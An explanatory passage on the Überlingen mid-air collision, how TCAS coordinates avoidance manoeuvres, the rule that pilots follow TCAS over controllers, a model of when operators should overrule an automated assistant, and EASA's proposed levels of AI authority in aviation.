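One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. Another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev's crew kept descending, the Boeing's crew descended as TCAS instructed, and the aircraft collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

The controller's screen did not show the instructions TCAS had given either crew. When the Tupolev started to descend, he had reason to think he had solved the problem, and he turned to a late-arriving flight on another workstation. He was covering both workstations alone while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual conflict warning on his display. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to ring him, but could not get through. The report from the Boeing's crew was the only message that could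 have told him about the opposing instruction, and it came 23 seconds after TCAS gave that instruction.

### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

About once a second, TCAS sends a radio signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft. Each reply gives the other aircraft's altitude, and the delay before it arrives gives the distance. TCAS then estimates the time left:

time to closest approach ≈ distance ÷ closing speed

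Two aircraft 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 800 knots would meet in 36 seconds. When this time falls below a limit that depends on altitude, TCAS compares climbing with descending and usually picks whichever would leave more vertical distance between the aircraft.

The first system to choose a direction sends its choice to the other by data link, and the other has to choose the opposite direction. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher identification number reverses its choice. The pilots don't have to talk to each other, and the controller has no part in the exchange.

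At Überlingen, this coordination worked as designed. The aircraft were at the same height, so the TCAS plan (Tupolev up, Boeing down) would have separated them. The controller's plan (Tupolev down, Boeing level) might have done so too. The aircraft collided because the crews followed different plans.

Letting each crew judge whether to follow TCAS can be disastrous, even when each decision looks reasonable in its own cockpit, because the two aircraft may move in the same direction. In a simplified model, each crew independently follows TCAS with probability q and otherwise moves the opposite way. The aircraft then move in the same direction with probability 2 × q × (1 − q), which is 50% if crews follow TCAS half the time, 18% if they follow it nine times in ten, and about 2% if they follow it 99 times in 100.

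The Tupolev's crew had no way to tell TCAS what they intended, and its software at the time was poor at recognising when an aircraft was moving against its instruction. A later version, compulsory in Europe since December 2015, checks whether the aircraft are still converging vertically. If one crew is not complying, it can reverse the instructions so that the complying crew moves out of the way. This is another way to infer the operator's intention from behaviour, and it takes none of the crew's time.

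### The rule since then

The conflict between controller and TCAS was already known in 2002. Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided after one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. But crews had incomplete and partly contradictory guidance. The Tupolev's operations manual treated keeping a visual lookout and obeying the controller as the most important protection against collisions, and TCAS as an additional aid.

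In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, and must never manoeuvre against it. They tell the controller as soon as they can, and the controller then stops giving that aircraft instructions that affect its path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. A crew may depart from the TCAS instruction if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall or nearby ground take priority.

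Under this rule, the crew know whom to believe, but they must still inform the controller while they are busy. Transponders can send the instruction to the ground automatically, and some control centres now display it. Such a display would have informed the Zurich controller up to 23 seconds sooner, if he had been looking at the screen that showed it.

### When should a rule replace judgement?

Suppose an assistant's instructions are right with probability p. An operator who judges each one will catch some of the wrong instructions but will also reject some of the right ones. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, judgement is better than obedience only if:

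(1 − p) × share of wrong instructions caught > p × share of right instructions rejected

Suppose an operator catches half of the wrong instructions and rejects 3% of the right ones. If the assistant is right 99% of the time, the operator should follow it without question, because rejecting instructions that seem wrong would prevent 0.5 errors per 100 instructions and add about 3. If the assistant is right 70% of the time, like the icing aid in Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, the same operator should overrule it when an instruction seems wrong, because doing so would prevent 15 errors per 100 and add about 2.

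Time pressure strengthens the case for a rule that the operator must obey the assistant, because hurried people catch fewer wrong instructions and deliberation uses up the available time. The need to coordinate also strengthens it, as with the two aircraft. TCAS also measures the distance between them about once a second, whereas a controller's radar picture takes several seconds to refresh. When the operator has better information than the assistant, or has enough time to get it, a rule of obedience wastes that advantage.

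A fixed rule fails when its assumptions are wrong. TCAS depends on the altitude that the other aircraft reports, so it can give a bad instruction if that altitude is wrong, and it cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. The 737 MAX's designers had in effect decided in advance that a program could push the nose down based on one sensor. Rules also need exceptions that people can apply in the time available. "Follow TCAS unless the stall warning sounds" is easy to apply in five seconds, but "follow TCAS unless you have good reason not to" would bring back the problem the rule was meant to solve.

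At the solvent plant, the engineers can decide before start-up what the assistant may do alone. They could allow it to turn off the heater as soon as it detects a probable leak, because the operator can easily turn it back on. They could also allow it to start closing the valve at minute 7 unless the operator has told it to wait, so an operator who is still on the radio would not delay the closure by staying silent. If closing the valve could endanger someone working on the pipe, the rule must also suspend the automatic closure when a person is reported there. The assistant can apply that condition only if the operator has told it what the technician said.

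### Authority in Europe's AI rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. Its 2024 guidance sets out who decides and who can intervene:

| Level | Who decides and acts | Can the human override it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | The human decides and acts, with support from the AI | The AI takes no action to override |
| 2: teaming | The AI can choose and carry out actions under human oversight | Yes, at any time |
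| 3A: advanced automation | The AI decides and acts, with a human monitoring remotely | Yes |
| 3B: advanced automation | The AI decides and acts alone | No |

At Levels 1 and 2, the human remains accountable for the operation. EASA says accountability at Level 3 will need separate thought. According to *Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025), one reason to have a system that nobody can override is to keep an aircraft safe after human oversight has been lost.

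The levels don't fully determine who should win a disagreement. TCAS is not AI in EASA's sense, but it would belong at Level 1, since on most aircraft it only gives an instruction and the pilot flies the manoeuvre. Yet the pilot has almost no freedom to refuse. A Level 2 system leaves the human free to override it but may act so fast that the human has little chance to do so. CODA's five-second window would formally preserve the controller's authority, but the controllers who saw it did not think they could use it.

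In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) warned that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that regulators ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. Measuring the operator's response time would be a good way to answer that, because it would show whether the operator can notice, understand and stop an action before it takes effect.

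Most of the framework is still a proposal. EASA published its first set of draft AI rules, covering Levels 1 and 2, in November 2025, and public comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. Guidance on Level 3 is at an even earlier stage. EASA (2026) released a draft in June and took comments until 12 August.

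Under the 2024 guidance, EASA also will not at first accept machine learning in the software and hardware whose failure would have the most serious consequences. So an AI assistant that advises on diversions is much closer to approval in Europe than one that could take the controls from a pilot.

### Pilots' unions and developers

The Air Line Pilots Association, a union of over 79,000 American and Canadian pilots, accepts AI as support but not as a replacement. Its president, Jason Ambrosi, says in CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* that the most important safety feature on an airliner will always be two well-trained and rested pilots.

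Developers also say humans will stay in charge, at least for now. Kairós Aeroespacial, which makes an assistant that helps crews compare options, describes the pilot as the decision-maker. Merlin Labs is testing a system that flies the aircraft and answers air traffic control by radio. On the flight CNN joined, the system changed course only after the test pilot said "Authorize". Merlin's chief executive, Matthew George, says the company wants to put AI alongside human pilots and is not about to remove them. CNN, however, describes fully autonomous flight as a possible later step for the industry.

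The union and the developers therefore disagree less about who makes the final decision today than about how many pilots an airliner will eventually need. Merlin argues that human error causes most accidents, and George puts the share at 80%. That figure does not show how many accidents an AI would prevent, because it leaves out the emergencies that pilots resolve and the new errors an AI would introduce.

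The union's case for a second pilot is strongest when the workload is heavy or one pilot suddenly falls ill. It is weaker when the concern is bad advice. In Skitka's experiment, pairs followed an aid's wrong instructions as often as people working alone. In the Tupolev, a second pilot noticed the conflict and said so, but the crew had no clear rule for resolving it.
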